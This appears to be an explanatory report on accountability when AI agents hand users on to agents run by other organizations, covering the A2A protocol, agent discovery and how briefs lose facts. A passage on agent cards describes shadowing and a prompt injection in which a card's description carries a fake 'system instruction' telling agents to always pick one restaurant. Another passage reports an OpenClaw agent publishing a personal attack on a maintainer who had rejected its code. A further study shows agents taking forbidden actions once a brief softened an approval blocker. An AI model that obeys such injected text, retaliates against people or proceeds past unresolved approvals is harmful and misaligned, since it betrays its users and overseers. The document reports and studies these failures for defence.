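# Accountability when AI agents hand people on to other organizations

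## What a hand-off between organizations is, and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that works toward a goal in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the research group Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the agent plans, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and starts again. A program that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so the study does not count it as an agent. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal.

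A hand-off happens when one organization's agent passes a user, or the user's task, to an agent or service that another organization runs. The first is the referring organization, and the second, whose agent or staff take over, is the receiving organization. Two or more consecutive hand-offs for one request form a chain.

Hand-offs take four forms. In the simplest, the agent gives the user a link or a phone number, and she makes contact and passes on the facts herself. The referring organization may never learn whether she got through. In a live transfer, another organization's agent takes over the conversation. In a subtask, the user stays with her original agent, which sends part of the work to another organization, such as calculating the benefits she could claim, and relays the answer. She may not know that a second organization took part. In a transaction, the agent commits her to something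 with a third party, such as a purchase or a booking.

Chains of this kind were still new in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that few organizations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Where a customer-service system did contain several agents, one typically routed the query to a specialist along with the full original context, which left little room for misunderstanding. An organization can easily require this when it owns both agents. But consumers' own agents had also begun to use companies' customer-facing services, and in those cases the agent and the service have different owners.

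### An invented example

In this invented case, a tenant facing eviction asks a general assistant, A, for help. She shares court papers that give the deadline for filing a reply. A writes a short brief, sends her a copy, and transfers her to B, an agent that checks people's entitlement to benefits. After its check, B books her with C, the appointment agent of a legal charity. Each letter stands for both the agent and the organization that runs it.

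A's brief leaves out the deadline. B does not ask whether there is one. C has no indication that the case is urgent, so it books an ordinary slot, which is too late to meet the deadline. The tenant loses $9,000.

If A had stated the deadline, she would have seen it in her own copy of the brief and filed in time, whatever B and C did. Because A did not, she could have met the deadline only with help from both B and C.

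| A states the deadline | B asks about deadlines | C finds an urgent slot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | She files in time |
| No | Yes | Yes | She files in time |
| No | Yes | No | She loses $9,000 |
| No | No | C has no reason to look | She loses $9,000 |

So A could have prevented the loss by itself, while B's question would have helped only if the charity had an urgent slot. Each organization can still defend its own part. A's brief was accurate but incomplete, B worked out her benefits correctly, and C booked the appointment that B requested.

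### Accountability and the ideas next to it

Sometimes a hand-off transfers only the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets a higher standard, in which intelligent delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries, clear intent and some mechanism for trust. None of this passed between A and B. The brief described the tenant's problem but left open who would answer to her if things went wrong.

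The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability in a way that much later work on algorithms has adopted. It is a relationship between an actor, which must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, such as a court, auditor, parliament or journalist, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens insists on this possibility, because without it the actor is only handing out information. The consequences need not be a fine, and the forum need not impose them itself; many ombudsmen have no power to sanction anyone but still get people redress. Openness alone is not enough either, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinize what is disclosed. A would still not be accountable if it published every brief it wrote but no one had the standing to question it about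 the tenant's.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws from this definition four things any scheme must settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The tenant's case leaves all four open. "For what" could mean the missing line in the brief, the question B never asked, or the whole $9,000. The forum could be the tenant herself, a consumer regulator, or whatever body oversees charities, and it may be that none of them has authority over all three organizations. It is also unclear whether a duty to explain begins when she complains or only when she sues.

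Liability is narrower, being a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. Writers frequently conflate it with responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and considering only who must pay leaves out a good deal. A could pay the tenant $9,000 in a confidential settlement without ever explaining what happened to the deadline, and B could have to explain itself to an ombudsman even if it owed her nothing.

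*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) gives the usual test for moral responsibility: people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. B's managers would plead ignorance, since no one told them about the deadline. Thompson limits that excuse because competent officials should expect the common patterns of fault and take precautions. A service that takes in tenants facing eviction can expect court dates. The software itself is not to blame, because it can help cause harm but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues repeat a point from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

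That leaves attribution, the work of establishing which agents and organizations caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues observe that with a single agent this is mostly record keeping. With a chain of agents, someone may have to reconstruct the events afterwards, and sometimes there is no single point of failure. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the tenant is in an accountability gap if none of the three organizations has to explain itself and put things right.

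### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of identifying who should answer for a decision is older than AI. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each official by what he or she caused and chose.

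By 2014 Thompson had described the limits of that approach. Even after individuals have been assigned as much blame as possible, the harm from a large failure may exceed the sum of their faults. Thompson's remedy is to investigate the failure, separate personal mistakes from defects in the organization's structure, and appoint named overseers to watch and repair that structure. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame next time. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 is a cautionary example. It declined to assign individual blame and wrote of a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea of which offices to redesign. However, Thompson's remedy requires someone with the authority to appoint the overseers. A government has that authority over its agencies, but nobody has it over A, B and C.

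Bovens described four ways a forum can choose whom to hold to account when there are many possible actors. It can choose the organization as a single body, the person at its head, any one member on behalf of all, or each person for his or her own part. Courts often treat the organization as the actor, so they don't have to work out who inside did what. This would help the tenant in the same way, because she would not need to discover which employee at A wrote the instructions for summarizing court papers. But she would still face three organizations, none of them in charge of the others, so either one must answer for all or each must answer for its own part. Courts face the same choice when several wrongdoers are responsible for the same loss. Bovens, writing about individuals in public bodies, found the one-for-all approach quick but crude, because it ignores how much each person contributed.

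Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues describe her work, the problem arises at several levels at once: no one in a software company makes all the development decisions, different teams write different modules and borrow others from outside, finished systems depend on other systems, and hardware adds its own faults. A hand-off is most like the case of systems that depend on other systems, except that the tenant's chain formed in response to her request, and no manufacturer assembled it or tested it as a product. Nissenbaum also observed that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from where someone made the decision that mattered. For the tenant, the visible cause is the late appointment at C, but the omission happened two organizations earlier, and C could not have known about it.

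*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem of many hands into four kinds. Inside an organization, accountability is spread across roles and teams. Between organizations, it is spread across supply chains, outsourcing, and the ties among providers, deployers and users. Recursive diffusion arises when agents create further agents, or models train other models, so that the list of contributors keeps changing. Finally, market power shields dominant firms, some of which write the rules they answer to. A company can often deal with internal diffusion by allocating responsibilities clearly and tracking them. This is harder between companies, because each boundary adds trade secrets and gaps in documentation, and gives every party someone else to blame.

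The framework is based on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Diffusion between organizations came up in 24 passages from the papers and 24 from the interviews, so both scholars and practitioners recognize it, though these counts don't measure how often it happens. Nguyen and colleagues also turned the framework into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 17 of the 20 conditions, including a five-layer supply chain under a license that disclaims all liability. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a software library after the project rejected the agent's code. No one could identify the agent's operator for more than a week. Nguyen and colleagues concede that OpenClaw may be an unusually bad case because it is the most autonomous agent on public record.

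More broadly, Nguyen and colleagues claim that some arrangements make accountability unachievable regardless of effort. Cooper and colleagues had earlier been more hopeful, and treated tracing harms through reused components as a technical challenge that engineers can address. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nguyen and colleagues reserve the unachievable end of their scale for candidates such as software, which cannot experience punishment or remorse. A, B and C are organizations, which a court can fine. For most conditions on the scale, new rules or a redesigned liability regime could restore accountability, although those who benefit from the present arrangement have reason to resist.

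### Three levels of shared governance

An organization's options for dealing with a bad hand-off depend on what it shares with the other organizations. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent. If A, B and C belonged to the same company, its managers could require a deadline field in every brief and read all the logs. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediating party. A referral network might make the deadline field a condition of membership, but A could not correct B's instructions itself and would depend on the network to enforce the rule. Open environments have no central authority, and A might have found B on the public internet a second earlier. Participants distrust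 each other by default and must check each interaction separately. Any common protection comes from standards they adopt voluntarily.

The whole chain takes the level of its loosest link, because the minimum counts. Even if A and B belong to the same well-run network, the tenant is in an open environment once B books with a charity outside it, whatever A's terms of service promised her. An organization can reach this level just by deciding where to deploy its agents, without the agents becoming more capable.

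### How acceptable parts make an unacceptable whole

Suppose that each of three organizations fails 5% of its users, that the failures are independent, and that any single failure is enough to harm the user. Her chance of getting through all three unharmed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

and her chance of failure is therefore 14.3%, nearly three times what any of the organizations sees in its own figures. Out of 1,000 users, about 143 come to harm, while each organization passes an audit that allows 5%. To hold the whole chain to 5%, each would have to fail no more than about 1.7% of users.

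Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. The total share of people affected would be 15% if no one experienced more than one of the three failures, and 5% if the same people experienced all three. Some overlap is likely where organizations buy agents from the same supplier, because every copy can have the same flaw.

The layout of the chain makes a larger difference. In the tenant's case B's question and C's urgent slot act as a backup for A's brief. If each of the three steps failed independently 5% of the time, a tenant like her would lose only when A omitted the deadline and the backup failed as well:

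0.05 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.005

That is a risk of about 0.5%. Now suppose B's designers assume that incoming briefs are complete, so B never asks. Without that backup, the risk rises to 5%, even though nothing has changed at A or C. B's error rate need not change either, since B is doing what its designers intended. Reid and colleagues point out that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and that failures can emerge while every agent behaves as designed. A's staff might score briefs on accuracy, B's staff might score benefits checks on arithmetic, and C's staff might score bookings on whether they filled a slot. None of their figures would then include the tenant's missed deadline.

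## How an agent finds and calls an agent run by someone else

Before A can pass the tenant to B, A's software has to find B's agent, deliver the brief and read the reply. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for these exchanges between agents run by different organizations. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, dates from March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's guide *A2A v1.0* (2026).

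Suppose A and B both use this version. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for each step, and Google Cloud's reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, defines the fields.

### From agent card to result

A starts with B's agent card, a published file that describes the agent and how to reach it. A can fetch the card from a fixed location on B's web domain or find it in a catalog. A's staff may also have put it in the agent's settings in advance. B's card might look like this, with placeholders for the addresses:

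```json
{
  "name": "Benefits Check",
  "description": "Works out which benefits a household can claim.",
  "provider": {"organization": "B", "url": "B's website"},
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "B's server", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"pushNotifications": false},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "key": {"apiKeySecurityScheme": {"location": "header", "name": "API-Key"}}
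  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "benefits-check",
    "name": "Benefits check",
    "description": "Checks entitlement and books follow-up advice.",
    "tags": ["benefits", "housing"],
    "examples": ["I'm behind on rent. What can I claim?"]
  }]
}
```

B itself wrote everything on the card. The card must give the agent's name, description, version and skills, but the provider field, which names the organization behind the agent, is optional.

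The next step is authentication. B's card requires a key with every request, and A has to get that key outside the protocol, perhaps by opening an account with B. The two organizations could also sign a contract at that point, though A2A does not require one. B must check the key each time, and A should check the certificate of B's server. B can tell from a simple key like this one that the request came from A, but not who the tenant is or whether she agreed to the referral.

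A then sends a message containing the brief. B may answer with a single message and leave it there, or it may open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and state. The tenant's task might look like this once B has finished:

```json
{
  "id": "task-81",
  "contextId": "case-4",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "history": [{
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
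    "parts": [{"text": "Tenant facing eviction, behind on rent. Please check her benefits and arrange legal advice."}]
  }],
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "result-1",
    "parts": [{"text": "She can claim housing support. Appointment booked with C."}]
  }]
}
```

The "user" in this record is A, because the label marks any message from the calling side. Tasks and messages have no standard field for the person with the problem. A2A also has no operation that moves a person's conversation from one agent to another, so A has to connect the tenant to B's chat by some other means, such as a link.

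While B works, the task moves through a set of states. Apart from a placeholder for "unknown", there are eight:

| State | Meaning | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | B has acknowledged the task | B has the brief |
| Working | B is processing it | B calculates her benefits |
| Input required | B needs more information | B could ask for court dates |
| Authorization required | B needs a credential or an approval | B could ask before booking with C |
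| Completed | The task finished successfully | B returns the result above |
| Failed | The task ended in an error | B's calculator breaks down |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | A withdraws the request |
| Rejected | B has decided not to do it | B does not take eviction cases |

The "input required" state might have helped the tenant. B's question would have gone to A, which already had the court papers and could have answered without troubling her. B would then have resumed the same task and known to ask C for an urgent slot. But the specification lets B decide when it needs more information, and a task in which B asks nothing is just as valid. B would also have to change the task's state, not just mention court dates in a passing message. A client that loses its connection can miss such messages, and the specification warns developers not to rely on them for critical information.

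The authorization state works similarly. If B needed approval to book with C, it would pause the task and explain what it wanted. A could approve, refuse or negotiate. If A were working for another agent, it could pass the request up, and a chain of paused tasks might lead back to a person. Any credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because otherwise every agent along the way could read it. Ghumare adds that the pause itself grants no permission, and that a credential A supplies for one interruption does not cover later requests.

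B returns its output as an artifact, the protocol's term for what a task produces. By default, A's request stays open until the task ends or B needs something. For longer jobs, A can check back periodically or receive live updates, and some agents can send notifications to an address that the caller registers. These updates cover only B's task, which closes before the tenant sees C. B's server sets the task's final state, so the official record lists the task as "finished successfully" even though the referral cost the tenant $9,000.

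A can ask B to cancel a task, but the attempt may fail, and a finished task cannot be canceled. If A noticed the missing deadline an hour later, it would have to open a new task in the same context and refer to the old one. Canceling B's task in time might not help either, because no rule requires B to undo a booking it has already made with C.

### Why the other agent stays closed

A2A's designers assumed that agents would be opaque, meaning that neither side can inspect the other's model, instructions, tools or reasoning. This lets organizations connect agents built on different software, and B doesn't have to reveal its methods to A. Ghumare writes that the caller gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

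This hurts the tenant. B's designers assumed that incoming briefs would be complete, and A cannot detect that assumption. A's staff could discover it only by asking B's staff or by sending B an incomplete test brief and checking the result.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to the tools and data it uses. B's agent might use MCP to look up benefit rates in a database, and would then decide what to do with them. When A calls B through A2A, by contrast, A leaves B's agent to decide how to do the work, whether to ask questions and whom else to involve. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* presents the two protocols as complementary, with agents calling one another through A2A and each using MCP for its own tools.

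The difference matters when something goes wrong. If B looks up the wrong rate, the mistake is easy to trace because B chose the query. If B fails to ask about a deadline, A has left the decision about what to ask to an agent it cannot inspect.

### What the record contains, and what it lacks

Each side can keep its own record of the exchange. A can save the card, its messages, the task's identifier, each change of state and the result. B can save all of that plus its internal work, including its call to C.

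But A cannot rely on B's copy, because B decides which messages stay in the task's history and may delete finished tasks. Ghumare warns that the protocol's software kits store tasks in the server's memory by default, so tasks are lost when the server restarts unless B's engineers connect a database. The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but also advises agents to log as little personal data as they can. A benefits check is sensitive and involves a lot of personal data, so B's engineers have to balance the two recommendations.

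A's record also stops at B. If B uses A2A to book with C, it opens a separate task, and C assigns the identifier for that task. B has no duty to give A the identifier or to disclose that it called another agent. In the mock task, A learns about C only because B happens to mention the appointment in its result. An investigator would need records from all three organizations and a way to match them.

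Other omissions mostly concern duties. B uses "submitted" to acknowledge the task and "completed" to report that the work is over, but neither status commits B to anything toward the tenant. These fields have no equivalent of Tomašev and colleagues' standard for delegation, under which responsibility moves with the task. The card has fields for the provider's website and a documentation link, but no standard field for a complaints contact. If the tenant wanted to object, she would have to work out for herself whether to write to A, B or C.

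A2A is a communication standard that its users can add to, so these gaps are not oversights in the ordinary sense. A and B could settle their duties in a contract or agree on an extension, which is the protocol's mechanism for adding fields. When Google donated the protocol, it named agent identity, delegated authority, governance policy and reputation as subjects for further standards. Delegation tokens and shared logs are attempts to address some of these subjects. Until organizations adopt such additions, two agents can follow every A2A rule and still leave the tenant with nobody to answer her.

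### How A picks B

The protocol assumes A has already decided which agent to call. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes catalogs of agents but notes that A2A has no standard way to query them. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, compares the sources agents can search but does not prescribe which to use. So A's developers choose the catalog, and whoever runs it can decide which agents it lists and in what order.

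From there, a routing agent (one that decides where to send a request) can discard candidates it cannot call because they use a connection method it doesn't support or require credentials it lacks. It can then compare the request with the skills listed on the remaining cards. A2A gives each skill a name, a description, tags and optional sample requests, but has no shared vocabulary for them. Ghumare observes that matching therefore relies on either a language model's judgment or a lookup in the developer's own table. Ghumare describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation". B's card would closely match a request from a tenant behind on rent, but A could not tell from the card whether B asks about court dates.

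Some products give the calling agent even less information. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a shortened card that keeps the name, description, connection details, version and skills but omits the provider and signatures, the parts most relevant to identifying who runs the agent.

#### What a signature proves

An organization may sign its card. Its software first puts the contents into a standard order and format, so that copies with different spacing produce the same text. It then computes a signature from that text with a private key. A checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the contents since the card was signed, even by one character of an address, the check fails.

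The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) calls this "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more cautiously says that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that A must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. Ghumare's reading is better, because the card itself can contain the address where A should fetch the public key. A swindler could write a card, sign it, and publish the key at an address in the card, and the signature would pass. The signature identifies B only if A already has good reason to believe that the key is B's, for instance because A keeps a list of keys it trusts.

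Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work meant for B goes elsewhere. Checking the card against a known key defeats this attack. In context poisoning, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. A signature doesn't help if the card's real owner wrote the instructions.

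In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) wrote several such descriptions for a simulated restaurant market. One contained a false end marker for the business description, followed by a "system instruction" that customers' agents must always choose that restaurant. Others used milder methods, such as invented awards, fabricated reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. A person might dismiss these as advertising, but a routing agent reads them as part of the evidence for its decision.

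A can check that it has reached the right server and that the card is intact. It can also find out whether B supports a feature such as notifications, because B must return an error if it does not. But even an honest card from a known organization does not show whether B does its job well, which is the most important question. A can learn that only from experience or from someone who has tested B, and the standard card has no field for either.

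### How agents choose in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* also gives some idea of how well agents choose when nobody is trying to deceive them. The Microsoft-led team built a market in which assistant agents shop on behalf of customers and service agents respond on behalf of businesses. The assistants can search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

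Each customer wanted between one and three items and one or two other features, such as live music. The researchers scored a purchase by

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. Take a customer whose order costs $20 on average, so that its value to her is $40. A restaurant that meets all her requirements for $18 gives her a utility of $22. One that charges $15 but has no live music gives her −$15, because she has paid for something that doesn't meet her needs.

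When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still did better than choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes or choosing the cheapest of them.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance.) Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the assistant's working memory and bring in poor offers early.

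Every model strongly favored the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality. An agent helping a tenant could therefore choose an automated service that replies within a second over a charity whose staff reply within the hour, even if only the charity asks about deadlines.

The experiments date from 2025, and newer models may choose better. But the simulation was easier than A's task in one respect, because it is simple to check whether a restaurant has live music, and the researchers could score the purchase immediately. The tenant's loss appeared only after two further hand-offs, and A had no way to learn of it, so A could not have used her case to rank B lower next time.

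### When the receiver pays for the referral

The assistants in these experiments had instructions to serve their customers and nothing to gain from choosing badly. A commercial routing agent may have a second interest, because businesses can pay for a higher ranking or for each customer it sends them.

By the same formula, a small payment can change the assistant's choice. Suppose a second restaurant also meets all the customer's requirements, but for $20. Her utility is $20 there and $22 at the $18 restaurant, so an assistant that considers only her utility picks the cheaper one. If the second restaurant pays the assistant's owner $3 per order, and the assistant adds that fee to her utility, the more expensive restaurant scores $23 and the assistant picks it instead. The customer pays $2 more than she needed to, but she has no reason to suspect anything because she still gets everything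 she asked for.

Her loss is small because both restaurants suit her. The loss can be much larger when the agents differ in quality, and the tenant can't easily judge that. A legal charity also probably can't afford referral fees, so a ranking that counts fees will tend to favor companies that charge their clients.

Fees can distort not only which receiver A chooses, but also whether A hands the tenant on at all and how well it briefs the receiver. If B pays A for each tenant it receives, A earns nothing by solving her problem itself, and nothing extra by taking the time to write a complete brief. Paying only for completed tasks would not fix this, since the tenant's task counts as completed.

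An outsider would struggle to detect any of it. The tenant sees only that A recommended B. A2A's standard card and task have no field for a referral fee, and A makes its choice before it sends the first message, so its exchange with B doesn't show the alternatives. To judge whether A chose fairly, a regulator would need the list of candidates A considered, the scores it gave them and its contracts with each.

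### How far companies have got

The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organizations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. It reported live use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, and Microsoft and Amazon had both built the protocol into their cloud platforms. But the announcement included no figure for hand-offs between companies, and a company can support A2A while using it only among its own agents.

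Published agent cards offer a rougher but more direct measure. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) requested a card from each web host listed in a large catalog of companies' programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 (about 0.3%) had one. Fifteen of those cards were at an outdated location that current A2A software does not check. A few led to MCP servers, whose owners apparently had no A2A agent and wanted a standard way to advertise their tools.

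Lane's count misses cards that companies share privately with partners, and business customers probably make up much of the early use. Still, the count fits what Reid and colleagues heard from Australian firms, few of which were deliberately connecting agents to one another. In mid-2026, an agent searching the open web for help would have found very few cards, and most of A's realistic candidates would have been organizations its staff had already picked.

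## How facts and conditions are lost when one agent briefs another

Once A has chosen B, A's agent has to summarize a conversation and a set of court papers in a few lines that B can act on. A fact can be missing from those lines, as the tenant's deadline was. It can be included but mean something different to B. Or B can understand it correctly but not treat it as binding, because A's agent wrote "she also mentioned a court date" instead of "she must file by June 19". In all three cases, the tenant can lose her $9,000 even if B does its own job correctly.

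Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one team controlled every agent. These experiments measure how well models brief one another, but not the complications of working across separate companies, such as different vocabularies and confidential records.

### What a brief leaves out

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

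One recommended remedy is a structured handoff, in which the sender fills in a fixed set of fields instead of writing a paragraph. The booking agent would then see that the departure airport field was blank, and would stop and ask. In a paragraph, nothing would show that the airport was missing. But a form only helps with facts its designers thought of, and B's designers, who had benefits in mind, might never have included a field for court dates.

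According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries first lose specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules, while the broad pattern survives. A filing deadline is therefore at risk. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a coding agent's conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a summary. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared from summaries of real sessions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a user's prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, B can look up benefit rates again, but not a court date that only A has seen.

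The sender also has to work out what the receiver doesn't know. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested whether 27 models could write instructions for a team of agents with different roles. The models did not reliably account for each recipient's perspective. Some instructions looked tidy but lacked background that the role needed, and others went to the wrong role.

Newer models do better, at least on details that researchers know to look for. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent delegated coding and other work to sub-agents under generic guidance such as "Include relevant context". In an audit of 292 builds for two details that the sub-agents needed, the lead agent had failed to pass one on in 29 (9.9%). Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did this in 4 of 18 builds, while the stronger Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The omissions were concentrated in a compliance-review task, where the affected builds averaged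 0.18 and the rest 0.44. The 9.9% is a minimum, because the audit did not count details that the lead agent passed on too late.

### One field, two meanings

Filling in every field doesn't guarantee that both sides understand them in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that share this order record:

| Field | Value | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading |
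|---|---|---|---|
| Item | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| Delivery date | 03-07-2026 | March 7 | July 3 |
| Quantity | 18 | 18 bags | 18 crates |

Software that checks the format would accept this record because the date and quantity are both in valid formats. Neither agent has a reason to ask questions. The buyer may not discover the problem until March, when no coffee arrives.

A unit field and an unambiguous date format would fix this order. Words such as "deadline" and "authorized" are harder to define precisely. Suppose A's brief did have a deadline field containing "June 19, 2026". A means the day by which the court must receive the tenant's reply. B reads it as the last acceptable day for an appointment and books her with C on the afternoon of June 19. All three organizations have the right date, but the tenant has no time left to prepare her reply.

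Organizations that share a set of rules can define such terms in advance and test their agents together. Their agreement can also settle whose reading prevails in a dispute; otherwise, each side can insist that its own agent acted correctly. Strangers on the open internet have no such agreement, so the agent writing the brief has to spell out the meaning. For example, "the court must receive her reply by this date" is much harder to misread than "deadline".

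### When a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious loss, in which the next agent receives a fact but no longer treats it as a reason to stop. In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. Its policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary. A reviewing agent notices this, but the brief for the next agent describes the approval as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

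Sun and colleagues call the missing approval a blocker: an unresolved condition that rules out certain actions. They describe each blocker with four fields:

- the stop status, meaning that the action must not go ahead yet
- the prerequisite, or what has to happen first
- the responsible authority, who can resolve the matter
- the fallback, which is what the agent may do in the meantime

Each run of the experiment had three stages. First, a reviewer with access to the full record identified the blocker. A model then wrote a brief, often under pressure to play down the problem or shorten the text. Finally, an executor chose an action from a list. The executor could see the brief, the goal and some notes, but not the policy or the approval records. The study covered 1,296 runs on six model configurations, and the reviewer found the blocker in every run. Permissions never changed between stages,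 so the executor never had a legitimate new reason to go ahead.

The researchers scored the brief and the action separately. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the brief omitted it, left out essential parts or made it sound optional.

| How the brief treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it across directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for someone downstream to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
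| Summarized it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortened it but kept the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarizing damaged the most briefs, but deferring ownership led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A likely reason is that an executor may still be cautious when a brief is garbled, but has a reason to proceed when the brief leaves the approval to an unnamed person later. In the tenant's chain, A might similarly write that "the legal charity will sort out any court dates". B would then have less reason to ask about them, and C would never learn that anyone expected it to handle them.

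#### Repairing the brief

The researchers next ran each of 64 briefs, nearly all damaged, through two executors, for 128 runs per version. When the briefs were left unrepaired, the executors recognized the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. When all four fields were restored, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

The stop status mattered most. When the repair left it out, the executors recognized the blocker in only 40.6% of runs and took the forbidden action in 7%. Leaving out any one of the other three fields led to no forbidden actions. In a separate comparison with newly written briefs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. Telling an agent that an approval is missing therefore does little to prevent the action unless the brief also states that the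 action must wait.

The repair probably looks stronger in this study than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. The executors had instructions to obey explicit blockers and not to treat caveats as obstacles, so a softened brief gave them little reason to stop. When the researchers restored the fallback, they also replaced the brief's recommended action with the safe one.

#### How a good result can hide a bad brief

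In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the same 64 briefs but told the executors to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, yet the blocker was still deactivated in 95.3% of the briefs. An evaluator who looked only at the final action would conclude that the briefing had worked, but the next agent to use the same brief without that instruction could easily take the forbidden action.

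The same could happen in the tenant's case. Suppose another client cancels and C sees her the next morning. She files in time, all three organizations record a success, and A's agent keeps leaving deadlines out of its briefs. The organizations discover the fault only when a later tenant can't get an early appointment and misses the deadline. To catch it earlier, A's staff would have to compare a sample of briefs with the court papers, including briefs from cases that ended well.

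The study's percentages can't predict how often A's briefs would fail. Its tasks are synthetic office problems with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, not exchanges between real companies. In the multistep summaries, a single model response simulated the whole sequence. The results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning deactivated 70.4% of blockers, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. The study is better evidence about which kinds of wording deactivate blockers, and a separate check supports it on that point. Five other models judged 240 of the briefs without knowing how the researchers had produced them. By majority vote, they found the blocker deactivated in about 90% of the altered or partly repaired briefs and in under 2% of those meant to preserve it.

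### How much of the trouble is miscommunication

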